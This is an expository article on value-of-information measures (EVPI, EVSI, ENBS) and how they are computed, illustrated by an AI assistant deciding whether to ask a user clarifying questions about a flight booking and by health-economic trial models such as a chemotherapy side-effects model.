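# How Much an AI System Should Ask About People's Preferences Before It Acts

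## The decision to ask or act, and the measures used for it

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information measures how much better someone can expect to choose after learning something than before. The concept applies whenever a person or a machine can either act at once or find out more first, and finding out more takes time, effort or money.

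An AI system that acts for somebody constantly has to choose between asking and acting. For example, a user may tell an assistant to book a flight without saying whether they would change planes to save money. The assistant can book what most people in that position would want, or it can ask. Asking takes the user's time and may annoy them, and both count toward the question cost. Booking without asking does no harm if the guess is right, but considerable harm if it is wrong.

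Health economists have worked on the same problem for decades, with clinical trials on patients taking the place of questions to users. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, studied donepezil, then a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks, and nobody knew how long the benefit lasted. The researchers asked thirteen clinical experts for their opinions and fitted a distribution to the answers, with a mean of 78 weeks and a standard deviation of 47. A health system could pay for the drug on that evidence or pay for more research to inform the choice.

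Claxton and colleagues separated the decision about which treatment to use today from the decision about whether to pay for more evidence. The choice of treatment depends only on which has the highest expected net benefit (health gains valued in money, minus costs), so uncertainty in the estimate matters only for the decision about evidence. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, explain why it matters there in terms of health. A health system with a fixed budget loses potential health gains when it picks the wrong treatment, so evidence that makes such mistakes less likely has a value that analysts can calculate.

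An assistant can sometimes act provisionally and ask later, for example by booking a refundable ticket. In Britain, managed access similarly gives patients a treatment provisionally while researchers continue to collect data. The manual of NICE (2022), the body that advises the English health service on what to fund, includes procedures for monitoring that data collection and updating the guidance afterwards. According to *NICE's new methods*, many countries have adopted managed access.

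### Where the measures come from

The measures were developed at Harvard Business School in the late 1950s. Robert Schlaifer, who had trained as a classical Greek scholar, had taken over the statistics course there when the school's only statistician retired. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled that Schlaifer read the standard authors, concluded that they had it all wrong, and began teaching his own version of statistics, which focused on business decisions and used managers' judgments. Howard Raiffa arrived in 1957 and tutored Schlaifer in mathematics. Schlaifer published *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* in 1959, and the two published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* together in 1961. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, credit the 1961 book with the first detailed account of the concepts.

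Ronald Howard was doing similar work at Stanford. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces the name "decision analysis" to a 1966 paper by Howard. In the same year he published "Information Value Theory", which calculated the value of clairvoyance, meaning learning an unknown exactly before choosing. The idea has older roots in mathematical statistics. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it back to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much each one reduces expected loss.

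Raiffa taught the problem as a tree with four moves. The decision maker picks an experiment, chance determines the result, the decision maker picks a final act, and chance reveals the truth. Raiffa explained in *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation with Fienberg (2008), that the first move can be a "null experiment", which means acting now. For an assistant making a booking, the four moves are its question, the user's answer, the booking, and the discovery of what the user really wanted. To value the question, the assistant has to work out in advance what it would believe after each possible answer. Schlaifer called these beliefs "preposterior".

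### A flight booking, and the value of knowing everything

Suppose the assistant has found two flights. Flight A is cheap and has one stop, while Flight B is direct and costs more. Before asking the user anything, the assistant thinks it 70% likely that the user cares more about price and 30% likely that the user cares more about time. These are its prior probabilities. The table gives the utility of each booking, a number for how good the outcome is for the user.

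| | Price-minded user (0.7) | Time-minded user (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Flight B | 60 | 90 | 69 |

If the assistant acts now, it books A, because A's expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, which is higher than 69. The 30% chance that A is the wrong choice may be a reason to ask first, but by the reasoning of Claxton and colleagues it is not a reason to reject A.

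How strong an argument depends on the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. Write θ for everything the assistant does not know, a for an act, U for utility and E for an average weighted by probability. Then

EVPI = E{ maxₐ U(a, θ) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) }

The two terms contain the same operations in a different order. The assistant learns θ before picking the best act in the left term, but has to pick one act for all cases in the right term. An assistant that knew the user's type would book A for price-minded users and B for time-minded ones, with an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97. Subtracting 76, the expected value of always booking A, gives an EVPI of 21. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its size gives the same number, because three times in ten the assistant would book A for someone to whom B is worth 70 more, and 0.3 × 70 = 21.

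Both factors matter, so a rule like "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" is a poor one. Dividing all the utilities in the table by ten leaves the assistant as unsure as before but lowers EVPI to 2.1. If each question lowers the user's utility by 5, none is worth asking.

EVPI is also highest where the decision is closest. The two flights are equally good when the probability that the user is price-minded is 7/11, or about 0.64, and EVPI peaks there at 25.5. *Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Maternal Influenza Immunisation in Low-Income Countries* reports a similar peak, with information worth most when the health system's threshold for a unit of health was about 100 to 125 dollars. At around 100 dollars, doing nothing was still the better choice in the model, but better information could have changed that.

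### One unknown among several

Real decisions have more than one unknown, and a question rarely touches them all. The expected value of partial perfect information, EVPPI, is the gain from settling only some of them, here called φ:

EVPPI(φ) = E{ maxₐ E( U(a, θ) | φ ) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) }

The inner average runs over whatever remains unknown once φ is known.

The flight example shows this if we add a second unknown, a one in ten chance that the user misses the connection on flight A. Flight A is worth 45 less than in the table if the user misses the connection and 5 more if they make it, so the averages stay the same. Learning the user's type is still worth 21. Learning whether the user will make the connection is worth 3.8, because the assistant would switch to flight B if it knew they would miss it. Learning both is worth 21.35, well below the sum of the two, because knowing the user's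 type already gives the assistant most of what it could gain from knowing about the connection.

*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* describes how trial planners compute EVPPI for groups of unknowns and consider measuring those with the highest values. The results can also determine the kind of study, such as a cohort study to find out how common a disease is or a randomised trial of a treatment. An assistant can rank possible topics for a question in the same way. The rest of the example again leaves out the connection, so the user's type is the only unknown and its EVPPI and EVPI are both 21.

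### What an imperfect question is worth

Users misread questions, answer in a hurry, or do not know their own minds. Suppose the assistant's question gets the right answer 80% of the time from either type of user. The expected value of sample information, EVSI, is the average gain from one particular imperfect study or question, whose result is y:

EVSI(y) = E{ maxₐ E( U(a, θ) | y ) } − maxₐ E{ U(a, θ) }

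For each possible answer, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities based on new evidence) gives the posterior, which is the probability the assistant holds after that answer.

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Posterior that the user is price-minded | Worth of A | Worth of B | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Price" | 0.62 | 0.90 | 92.3 | 62.9 | A |
| "Time" | 0.38 | 0.37 | 49.5 | 78.9 | B |

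On average the assistant can expect 0.62 × 92.3 + 0.38 × 78.9 = 87.2, which is 11.2 more than it gets by acting now. This difference is the EVSI, and it is a little over half of EVPI. Analysts can calculate EVSI by hand when there are two user types and two answers, but they estimate it by simulation for models with dozens of unknowns.

The same gain can be calculated from the cases where the question changes the booking, which are those where the user answers "time". In 24% of all cases that answer is right, and the user gets a flight worth 70 more. In 14% the user actually cares more about price, and gets a flight worth 40 less. The average gain is therefore 16.8 − 5.6 = 11.2. The question is well worth asking even though it leaves the user worse off about one time in seven.

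The same calculation for any reliability r gives an EVSI of 49r − 28. This equals 21, the full EVPI, at r = 1 and falls to zero at r = 4/7, about 57%. Below that point, the assistant would do best to book A whatever the user replied, so the question has no value.

The last measure brings in the price. The expected net benefit of sampling, ENBS, is

ENBS(y) = EVSI(y) − c(y)

where c is the cost of the study or question. Jackson and colleagues, who write all these measures as reductions in loss instead of gains in utility, point out that benefit and cost must be on the same scale. For a trial the scale is usually money. For an assistant, somebody has to decide how many points of utility an interruption costs, and there is no market price to look up. At a cost of 5, the flight question has an ENBS of 6.2, so the assistant should ask it.

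### Upper limits, and answers that change nothing

EVSI can never exceed the EVPPI of whatever the question is about, and EVPPI can never exceed EVPI. An assistant that already knows the user's type could always imitate one that asks, by generating a random reply that is right 80% of the time and booking as if the user had given it. It would then do as well on average as the assistant that asked. Since it could also ignore the random reply and use what it knows, it must do at least as well. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows everything can ignore all but one of the facts and match an assistant that knows only that one. Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the data must bear on the other unknowns only through φ. A question about price that also revealed the travel date could be worth more than the EVPPI of the user's type.

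*Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone* reports these measures for preventing infections and fever in elderly stroke patients. With a year of full health valued at 50,000 euros, EVPI was 8,959 euros per person. The most influential group of unknowns, the probabilities of different degrees of disability under one combination of all three drugs, had an EVPPI of 3,353 euros. A further study had an EVSI of 1,697 euros at the smallest size considered and 7,549 euros at the largest. The larger figure can be more than twice 3,353 because the study would collect data on all eight treatment strategies, so its limit is the EVPPI of all eight groups of probabilities taken together.

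Leaving aside what it takes to obtain, information also cannot have a negative value on average, because the decision maker can ignore it. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) proves this for perfect information, and the argument also holds for imperfect answers if the decision maker weighs them correctly. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of university lecture notes, adds that the value is above zero when an experiment is free and its outcome might change the final decision, so waiting for the outcome is strictly better than deciding now.

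An answer that could not change the decision is worth nothing, even if it teaches the assistant a good deal about the user. Suppose A is the best booking after every possible reply. The assistant's estimate of A's value will rise after some replies and fall after others, but its average over the replies must equal the current estimate of 76, because the posteriors average out to the prior. The assistant would therefore book A whether or not it asked, and expect the same value from it.

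### When to stop asking

The basic stopping rule is to ask while the best available question has a positive ENBS, and to act when none does. Suppose the user will tolerate at most two questions, and each one asked reduces the net benefit by 5. Suppose also that the two answers are equally reliable and their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

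After "price", the second question is worth 0. Even if the user then said "time", the two answers would cancel out, the probability would return to 0.7, and the assistant would still book A. After "time", a reply of "price" would change the booking from B back to A. That happens 42% of the time, and the average gain from the second question is about 2.9, which is less than 5. So the assistant asks only one question before booking, whichever answer it gets.

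A rule based on EVPI would have led to different decisions. The remaining EVPI is 6.8 after "price" and 14.7 after "time", both above the cost of a question, so an assistant that asked for as long as EVPI exceeded the cost would ask again in either case. After two replies of "time", EVPI would still be 5.1, and the assistant would ask a third question even though no single answer could by then change the booking. Claxton and colleagues call an EVPI above the cost of research "the necessary but not the sufficient condition" for going ahead. EVPI is therefore useful for ruling questions out, but the decision to ask a particular question depends on how much its answer can be expected to improve the choice.

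With these utilities, asking a question that gets a correct answer 80% of the time and reduces utility by 5 is worthwhile only when the probability that the user is price-minded is between 0.41 and 0.80. The prior of 0.7 is inside this range, and the two posteriors, 0.90 and 0.37, are outside it.

The number of bits a question yields would also be a misleading measure of its value. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* recounts that Dennis Lindley measured how informative an experiment is with Claude Shannon's mutual information, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, whether or not that reduction affects a decision. By this measure, the first flight question yields 0.24 bits. If the answer is "time", a second question yields slightly more, 0.26 bits, but is worth about a quarter as much as the first. If the answer is "price", the second question yields 0.10 bits but is worth nothing.

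The stopping rule is myopic, meaning that it values the next question as if it were the last. This matters after the answer "time" if the assistant may ask more than two questions. The second question is worth only 2.9 by itself, but 42% of the time it brings the assistant back to a probability of 0.7, where a further question has an ENBS of 6.2. Counting that chance, the second question is worth about 5.6, which makes asking it better than stopping by about half a point. The loss from the myopic rule is small here, but it is larger where single answers are weak and only several together can change a decision.

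The value of an answer also depends on how often it will be used. Trial planners multiply EVSI by the number of patients who could benefit before they subtract the cost of the study, which is how an expensive trial can pay for itself. Similarly, an answer from a user who flies often can be reused for later bookings. If the second answer after "time" served for two bookings like this one, it would be worth 5.9, which would be enough on its own to justify asking. However, these figures assume independence, which may make them too high. A user who misunderstood the first question may well misunderstand the second, and then the second answer adds less than the figures suggest.

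### What the assistant does not know

In the formulas θ can stand for anything. In practice it matters a good deal what sort of thing it is.

Some of the unknowns are facts about the world, such as whether the connection on flight A will hold. Asking the user about this has no value because the user doesn't know either, but the fact itself has an EVPPI of 3.8. The assistant should look up the airline's record, provided that doing so reduces expected value by less than 3.8.

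Other unknowns are details of the task. Suppose the user wrote "Friday", there is a one in ten chance that they meant Friday of next week, and a ticket for the wrong day is worthless. Settling the date is then worth a tenth of 76, or 7.6, so a question that costs 5 is worth asking. People nearly always know which day they are travelling, so their answer is almost perfectly reliable and EVSI is close to EVPPI.

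Preferences are harder to ask about. Only the user can tell the assistant whether they care more about price or time, but they may never have thought about what four hours in an airport are worth to them. Preference elicitation, which means finding out what people want by asking them or offering them choices, has had this problem from the start. Raiffa told Fienberg that when he and Schlaifer collected judgments in the 1960s, people gave different answers about the utility of money depending on whether the question was about gains and losses or total assets. Raiffa and Schlaifer dealt with this by asking both ways and confronting people with the inconsistencies, which adds a second question and the burden of answering it.

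Health economics mostly avoids this difficulty. Claxton and colleagues treat the facts as uncertain and the value of health as fixed. They set it at 50,000 dollars per quality-adjusted life year, try other values from 1,000 to 100,000, and leave the choice to the decision maker, who will know which value to use even if the analyst may not. An assistant booking a flight can look up fares and flying times, but it doesn't know how the user weighs them, which is the kind of value Claxton and colleagues could leave to someone else. The same algebra applies, since U depends on θ in both cases. However, the 80% is less well supported than its counterpart in a trial, where a statistical model gives the chance of each result for each possible truth, because the assistant's figure is a guess about how people answer questions.

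Raiffa and Schlaifer heard a version of this objection early on, from sceptics who doubted that anything solid could rest on judgmental probabilities. The sceptics had a point, since Raiffa reports that experts' ranges, which should have contained the true value half the time, contained it about a third of the time. The statistician Jimmy Savage replied that it is better to build on shifting sands than on a void. That seems right as a defence of using rough numbers at all, but how rough they can be depends on the case. With a prior of 0.7, the first flight question is worth asking if users answer correctly more than about 67% of the time, so the assistant does not need to know whether the true figure is 75% or 85%. It does need to know this for a question that would be only just worth asking at 80%.

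## A chemotherapy trial: computing what more data is worth

Computing the EVSI of the flight question took a few lines of arithmetic, but a trial with 150 patients in each arm can produce 22,801 different pairs of side-effect counts, and it has other outcomes too. Analysts use simulations instead, which for a long time were so slow that few people ran them. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, attributed the small number of published examples to the computing burden.

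Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), a team that included the developers of several of the methods, tested four faster methods on three health economic models in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*. One of the models compares two chemotherapy treatments with equal clinical outcomes. The new treatment causes fewer side effects but costs £420 per patient, compared with £110 for the standard one. A health system has to decide whether fewer side effects are worth an extra £310 per patient, and whether to run a trial first.

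### From uncertain inputs to net benefit

The model starts from the probability that a patient has side effects under each treatment. It then follows patients with side effects for 15 days. Each day they may stay in care at home, go into hospital, recover or die, with fixed probabilities. Each state has a cost and a quality of life, and adding these up gives the average cost and health of patients on each treatment. Valuing a year of full health at, say, £30,000 lets the model combine the two into a net benefit.

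Heath and Baio (2018) use the same model and count 14 inputs in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information using Efficient Nested Monte Carlo*. Nobody knows the inputs' exact values, so each has a probability distribution based on earlier data or expert opinion. In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, or PSA, the computer draws a value for every input, runs the model, records the net benefit of each treatment, and repeats this thousands of times. Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2020) recommend saving the results as a spreadsheet in *Computing the expected value of sample information efficiently*. Each row contains one possible set of input values, followed by the net benefits the model calculated from them.

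The treatment with the higher average net benefit across all the rows is the best choice today. Analysts can also compute EVPI from the table without running the model again. It is the average of the higher net benefit in each row, minus the average for today's best choice. Several countries require a PSA anyway, so analysts usually have the table before they consider a trial.

The proposed trial would provide data on six of the model's 14 inputs. Counting side effects in each arm would help estimate the probability of side effects under the standard treatment and the proportion by which the new one changes it. Following the patients who have side effects would help estimate the probabilities of going into hospital, dying, and recovering at home or in hospital. The trial would not measure costs or quality of life, but Heath and Baio found that knowing those six inputs exactly would remove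 90% of the uncertainty in the model.

### Nested Monte Carlo

Computing EVSI requires the average net benefit of each treatment given each possible trial result. Nested Monte Carlo simulates the trial many times and analyzes each simulated result as researchers would analyze a real one.

1. Draw S sets of inputs from the prior and run the model on each. The higher of the two average net benefits is the value of deciding now.
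2. For each of the S sets, simulate one trial. If the set has a 40% probability of side effects under the standard treatment, for example, each of the 150 simulated patients on it has a 40% chance of them.
3. For each simulated trial, update the distributions of the inputs with Bayes' theorem, and draw R new sets of inputs from the updated distributions.
4. Run the model on those R sets, average the net benefit of each treatment, and keep the higher average.
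5. Average the S numbers from step 4 and subtract the value of deciding now.

Step 4 takes the most computing time because each of the S simulated trials needs R model runs, or S × R runs in all. A small R saves time but biases the result upward, since the higher of two noisy averages is often higher partly by chance. Heath and colleagues set both numbers to 100,000 to get a benchmark they could trust, which required ten billion runs and 42 days of computing.

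Most analysts would not go that far. Heath and Baio give about 1,000 for S and at least 600 for R as standard choices, or 600,000 runs. At the benchmark's speed these would take about four minutes, though the estimate would be much rougher. But the chemotherapy model is unusually fast, at well under a millisecond per run. If a model takes one second per run, 600,000 runs take a week, and the analyst has to repeat them for every other trial design.

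### Four ways around the inner loop

The faster methods estimate the averages in step 4 without R new runs for every simulated trial. We can check them by hand on a small example adapted from Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*. A new drug cures a disease with probability θ, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Nobody recovers without the drug. Suppose the drug costs £500, a cure is worth £1,000, and a trial would treat four patients.

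All five possible results, from no cures to four, are then equally likely. After x cures, the expected cure rate is (x + 1)/6, so the drug's expected net benefit is −£333, −£167, £0, £167 or £333. Deciding now has an expected net benefit of £0, and the health system would expect to gain from the drug only after three or four cures. The EVSI is therefore (167 + 333)/5 = £100 per future patient, compared with an EVPI of £125.

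Strong's regression method simulates one trial for each row of the PSA table, reduces the trial's data to one or a few numbers, and fits a curve that predicts the row's net benefit from them. In the drug example, the summary is the number of cures. Rows with three cures come from many different values of θ, but their net benefits average £167, and a curve fitted through thousands of rows passes close to that average. The method doesn't require running the model again. It assumes that the summary keeps the information in the data that is relevant to net benefit, and that the curve is flexible enough. Kunst and colleagues warn that a good fit becomes difficult with more than five or six outcomes. The chemotherapy trial has six, and Heath and colleagues had some trouble finding a regression that fitted it.

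Nicolas Menzies's method reweights the existing rows. If three out of four patients are cured in a simulated trial, each row gets a weight in proportion to its likelihood, which is the probability that its θ would produce that result. The probability is 41% for θ = 0.8 and 2.6% for θ = 0.2, so a row with θ = 0.8 counts 16 times as much as one with θ = 0.2. The weighted average of the net benefits is again £167. This works for any number of outcomes, but the analyst has to write down an exact formula for the likelihood, and the computer has to evaluate it for every pair of row and simulated trial. Ten times as many rows therefore take a hundred times as much computation.

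Hawre Jalal and Fernando Alarid-Escudero assume that the prior and the data are roughly normal, or bell-shaped. They express the amount of information in the prior as a number of patients, N₀. *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2025) gives the example of a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which holds as much information as ten patients of whom two responded. After a trial with N patients, the best estimate of an input gives the trial's average a weight of N/(N + N₀) and the prior mean the rest. The uniform prior in the drug example has an N₀ of 2, so a trial of four patients gets a weight of two thirds. The method fits a regression of net benefit on the inputs, moves each drawn input toward its mean to simulate researchers' estimates after a trial, and uses the regression to predict net benefit at the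 new values. Once N₀ is available, trying another sample size takes almost no extra computation.

Published accounts differ on how far to shrink the inputs toward their mean. In Li and colleagues' equations, N/(N + N₀) is the ratio of two variances, so each draw's distance from the mean should be multiplied by the square root of that ratio, here 0.82. This gives an EVSI of £102 for the drug trial, close to the true £100. In their step-by-step instructions, Kunst and colleagues multiply by the ratio itself, which would give £83.

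The last method, moment matching, comes from *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation* and keeps a small part of the nested simulation. The averages that researchers might hold after a trial usually have a distribution of much the same shape as the prior distribution of net benefit, only narrower. Its variance equals the prior variance minus the average variance that remains after the trial. The remaining variance differs little from one simulated trial to the next, so 30 to 50 simulated trials are enough to estimate it. Heath and Baio then rescale the prior draws:

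INB* = μ + (INB_φ − μ) × √(σ² − σ_X²) / σ_φ

INB is the net benefit of the new treatment minus that of the standard one, and μ and σ² are its mean and variance in the PSA table. INB_φ is the average INB for given values of the inputs that the trial informs, and σ_φ is its standard deviation. σ_X² is the average variance of INB after the trial. The EVSI is the average of INB* with negative values counted as zero, minus μ if μ is positive. In the drug example, the trial removes two thirds of the variance, so each draw's distance from the mean is multiplied by 0.82, and the answer is again £102.

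Moment matching is most accurate for trials with more than 20 patients, particularly when the data are counts. It can be wrong for smaller trials, such as the one in the drug example. If the drug cost £850, even curing all four patients would raise its expected worth only to £833, so the trial could not change the decision and its EVSI would be zero. But the rescaled draws vary smoothly and some lie above £850, so moment matching would give an EVSI of about £2.

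### Speed and accuracy on three models

Heath and colleagues also tested the methods on a model of chronic pain and one of colorectal cancer screening. The table gives the computing time in minutes.

| Model | Nested Monte Carlo | Regression | Reweighting | Gaussian approximation | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 60,480 | 6.45 | 4.45 | 7.47 | 1.48 |
| Chronic pain | 223,200 | 12.05 | 86 | 22.27 | 2.46 |
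| Colorectal cancer | not feasible | 27.24 | 91 | 7.17 | 492 |

The computation times depend partly on choices the team made. Reweighting was quick on the chemotherapy model because it used only 20,000 of the 100,000 rows. Using all of them would have taken over two hours. Moment matching was the fastest method on the two quick models but by far the slowest on the colorectal cancer model, which is slow to run and had to be run 250,000 more times.

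All four estimates for the chemotherapy trial came close to the nested benchmark. When the team repeated each calculation 200 times, only moment matching had a 95% interval that contained the benchmark, but its estimates varied the most. The other three methods were slightly off. In the chronic pain model, the intervals for moment matching and reweighting contained the benchmark at every sample size from 10 to 150, and regression had the narrowest intervals.

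Regression did give the wrong EVSI for the chronic pain model with one choice of summary. The proposed study would ask patients about their quality of life, scored from 0 to 1, and the obvious summary, the mean and variance of the scores, failed. The team had to use the geometric means of the scores and of one minus the scores, which contain all the information in the data about the underlying beta distribution. The team also had a nested benchmark to check the result against, which an analyst who uses regression to save time will not have.

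Reweighting failed on the colorectal model when the proposed study had 1,500 participants. The drug example shows why. After two cures in four patients, a row with θ = 0.6 gets 92% of the weight of a row with θ = 0.5. After 750 cures in 1,500 patients, it gets about one twenty-trillionth. Nearly all the weight then falls on the few rows closest to the data, and the average over them is unreliable. Reweighting used only 2,500 rows here, and it slightly overestimated the EVSI for studies with 500 or more participants.

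Apart from that, the four methods agreed on colorectal cancer, but there was no benchmark to check them against. They all relied on the same PSA, with 5,000 rows at most, so an error in it would have affected every estimate. Heath and colleagues point out that even a small error can change a recommendation about a common disease, because analysts multiply EVSI by the number of patients.

### Choosing how much data to collect

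When EVSI takes minutes to compute, analysts can calculate ENBS for many sample sizes and choose the size with the highest ENBS. Jackson does this in *Plots of Value of Information measures* (2024) for a related version of the chemotherapy trial that informs only the odds ratio of side effects between the treatments. The trial costs about £7.5 million to set up and £35,000 for each pair of patients, one per arm. The decision affects 46,000 people a year for ten years, and a year of full health is worth £20,000.

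| Patients per arm | ENBS (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 48.2 |
| 100 | 63.8 |
| 150 | 72.1 |
| 250 | 80.2 |
| 300 | 82.2 |
| 450 | 84.1 |

The best size is 450 patients per arm, three times the 150 that Heath and colleagues assumed. Each additional 50 patients per arm cost £1.75 million. Going from 50 per arm to 100 adds about £17.4 million in EVSI across the population, but going from 250 to 300 adds only about £3.7 million, and beyond 450 the extra patients cost more than they add. The peak is very flat, with every size from 250 to 750 per arm within 5% of the maximum. Jackson suggests that decision makers might accept the cheapest trial in that range, since the costs and the number of future patients are uncertain.

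The value placed on health matters much more than the exact sample size. At £50,000 for a year of full health, the best trial still has 400 patients per arm, but its ENBS is only £0.4 million. This is probably because the treatment with fewer side effects is already the clear choice at that value, so a trial would seldom change the decision.

Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, used regression to compare 24 designs for a trial of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. For people leaving a behavioural weight management service, a two-year trial with 2,000 participants had a higher EVSI than one with 500, at £20.58 per person against £17.06. The larger trial would add £556,514 in value across the population but cost £569,500 more, so the smaller one was slightly better. For people leaving any of five weight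 loss services, the larger trial was clearly better, with an ENBS of £13.2 million, because nearly 90,000 people a year could use the result. For people leaving a diabetes remission programme, the same trial had almost as high an EVSI per person but would lose £2.4 million, because only 960 people a year would benefit.

A trial can decide when to stop recruiting as its data come in. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, recalculate ENBS at each interim analysis and stop recruiting when it is no longer positive. To save computing time, they first calculate the value of perfect information minus costs. If that is not positive, the trial can stop without simulating future data. Their ENBS also includes outcomes for patients outside the trial who receive usual care while it runs. Similarly, a fare may rise while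 an assistant waits for a user's reply.

Like the rule for the flight questions, this stopping rule is myopic, and Dymock and colleagues give a correction. The value of going on to the next analysis, with the option of one more after it, is the current ENBS plus the average of the following ENBS with negative values counted as zero. Each further step multiplies the computation, so with 1,000 simulated datasets per analysis, looking three analyses ahead takes a billion datasets. Dymock and colleagues therefore suggest looking one or two steps further only when the next batch of data appears not to be worth its cost but perfect information would be.

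### Missing answers, biased records and newer software

The chronic pain study assumed that a random 68.7% of patients would return their questionnaires. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, let the chance of a missing outcome depend on a patient's age and other illnesses. In their chemotherapy model, half the outcomes from 1,000 patients were missing. The usual correction would double the sample to 2,000, but recovering the original EVSI took about 2,450 patients, because filling in the gaps statistically adds noise and nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will be missing. The loss of EVSI was greater when missingness depended on the outcome itself. An assistant's questions could likewise lose value if the users who ignore them differ from those who answer.

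Data from ordinary practice have another weakness, because doctors and patients choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, estimate that data from about 2,250 such patients are worth the same as data from 1,000 patients in a randomised trial, even after the analysis corrects for the differences between the groups. A standard formula gives 1,792. An AI assistant has a similar problem with past behaviour. It can check a user's old bookings without asking the user anything, but if an employer's travel policy dictated them, each one is weaker evidence of the user's own preferences than an answer would be.

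Other recent work speeds up particular steps. Li and colleagues estimate N₀ by regression, which took less than four minutes in each of seven test cases, while the older simulation method took between three minutes and almost five hours. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) reduces the number of simulated results needed in the outer loop, using engineering examples such as slope stability. The best technique depended strongly on the problem. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* applies EVSI to the number of patients needed to check a risk prediction model.

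Analysts no longer have to program most of this themselves. RDocumentation's *voi* describes a package for the statistical language R that offers regression, reweighting and moment matching, along with a simple calculation of ENBS. Breeze and colleagues used a free web tool, which takes only the PSA table and the summaries of the simulated trials as input.

### From patients to questions

To estimate what a batch of questions for one person is worth, an assistant can replace the PSA table with a list of preferences the person might have and record the utility of each act in every row. Short batches do not require simulated answers, because the assistant can go through every possible set of replies. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 sets and ten have 1,024. For each set, the assistant reweights the rows by the likelihood of those replies under each row's preferences, then finds the best act.

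This makes reweighting the most suitable of the four methods. It can handle any mixture of questions, and a batch of ten is far smaller than the size at which the weights collapsed in the colorectal model. It mainly requires a formula for how likely each reply is given each preference, like the guessed 80% for the flight question.

Regression needs only simulated replies, which helps when users answer in their own words. But someone has to choose how to summarize those replies, and the chronic pain model shows that a reasonable choice can be wrong. The Gaussian approximation suits repeated ratings of the same thing, but Kunst and colleagues warn that it can be inaccurate when N₀ is small, as it is for a new user about whom the assistant knows little. Moment matching is the least suitable because they also found it unreliable for samples smaller than ten. As with the £850 drug, it could assign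 a positive value to questions that cannot change what the assistant does.

An assistant can use ENBS to choose how many questions to ask in a batch, just as researchers use it to choose the size of a trial. Suppose that interrupting the user about the flight lowers utility by 4 points and each question lowers it by 1 more, so that a single question still lowers it by 5. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the ENBS is 6.2 for one question, 8.9 for three, 9.2 for five and 8.4 for seven. Five questions give the highest ENBS, but three come within 5% of it, so by Jackson's reasoning the assistant could reasonably stop at three. The case for three is stronger in practice, because one user's errors are unlikely to be independent.

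## How value-of-information estimates go wrong

The flight calculations used exact sums, and the assistant's probabilities were correct by assumption. A real assistant estimates its numbers by simulation, starts from a prior that may be far off, and relies on a model that leaves things out. Some of these errors make it ask useless questions, and others stop it from asking questions it badly needs to ask.

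If a system's beliefs are correct and its calculations are exact, asking can do harm only through the burden of the question itself. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian, one who revises probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. The first term in the formula for EVSI is therefore never smaller than the second. The proof assumes that every average is computed exactly and uses the decision maker's own probabilities.

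### Noise that looks like information

The same inequality biases nested Monte Carlo estimates upward when there are few inner runs. *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* (Oakley, Brennan and colleagues, 2010) traces this bias to the step that picks the highest of several noisy averages.

Suppose two flights are equally good and a question would tell the assistant nothing about either. For each possible reply the assistant simulates R trips on each flight, takes the higher average, and compares it with an accurate figure for acting now. If single trips vary with a standard deviation of σ and the errors are independent, the question appears to be worth

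bias = σ / √(πR)

With σ = 10, the bias is 1.78 points at R = 10 simulated trips and 0.18 at R = 1,000. In a batch where each extra question subtracts 1 point, the assistant would therefore ask this worthless question if it used ten simulated trips but not if it used a thousand. The bias also grows with the number of options, and is 1.5 times as large for three equally good flights as for two, and 2.7 times as large for ten.

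Simulating more replies does not reduce the bias, because it is the same on average for each one. Oakley and colleagues tested this on a model of two drugs with 19 unknowns. On a scale where the model's EVPI was 100, the EVPPI of the response rate to one drug was 15.1. Ten inner runs added a bias of about 15.5, which more than doubled the estimate. With 10,000 outer runs, the 95% interval would have been only 1.4 either side, so the inflated estimate would have looked precise. With 500 inner runs, the bias was 0.25.

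The bias is largest when the options are close. In another example from Oakley and colleagues, two options have true net benefits of 9,000 and 10,000, and a single run has a standard deviation of 1,500. One run per option gives a bias of about 400, but with 100 runs per option the worse option hardly ever has the higher average, and the bias practically disappears. If the two options were equally good, 100 times as many runs would still leave a tenth of the bias.

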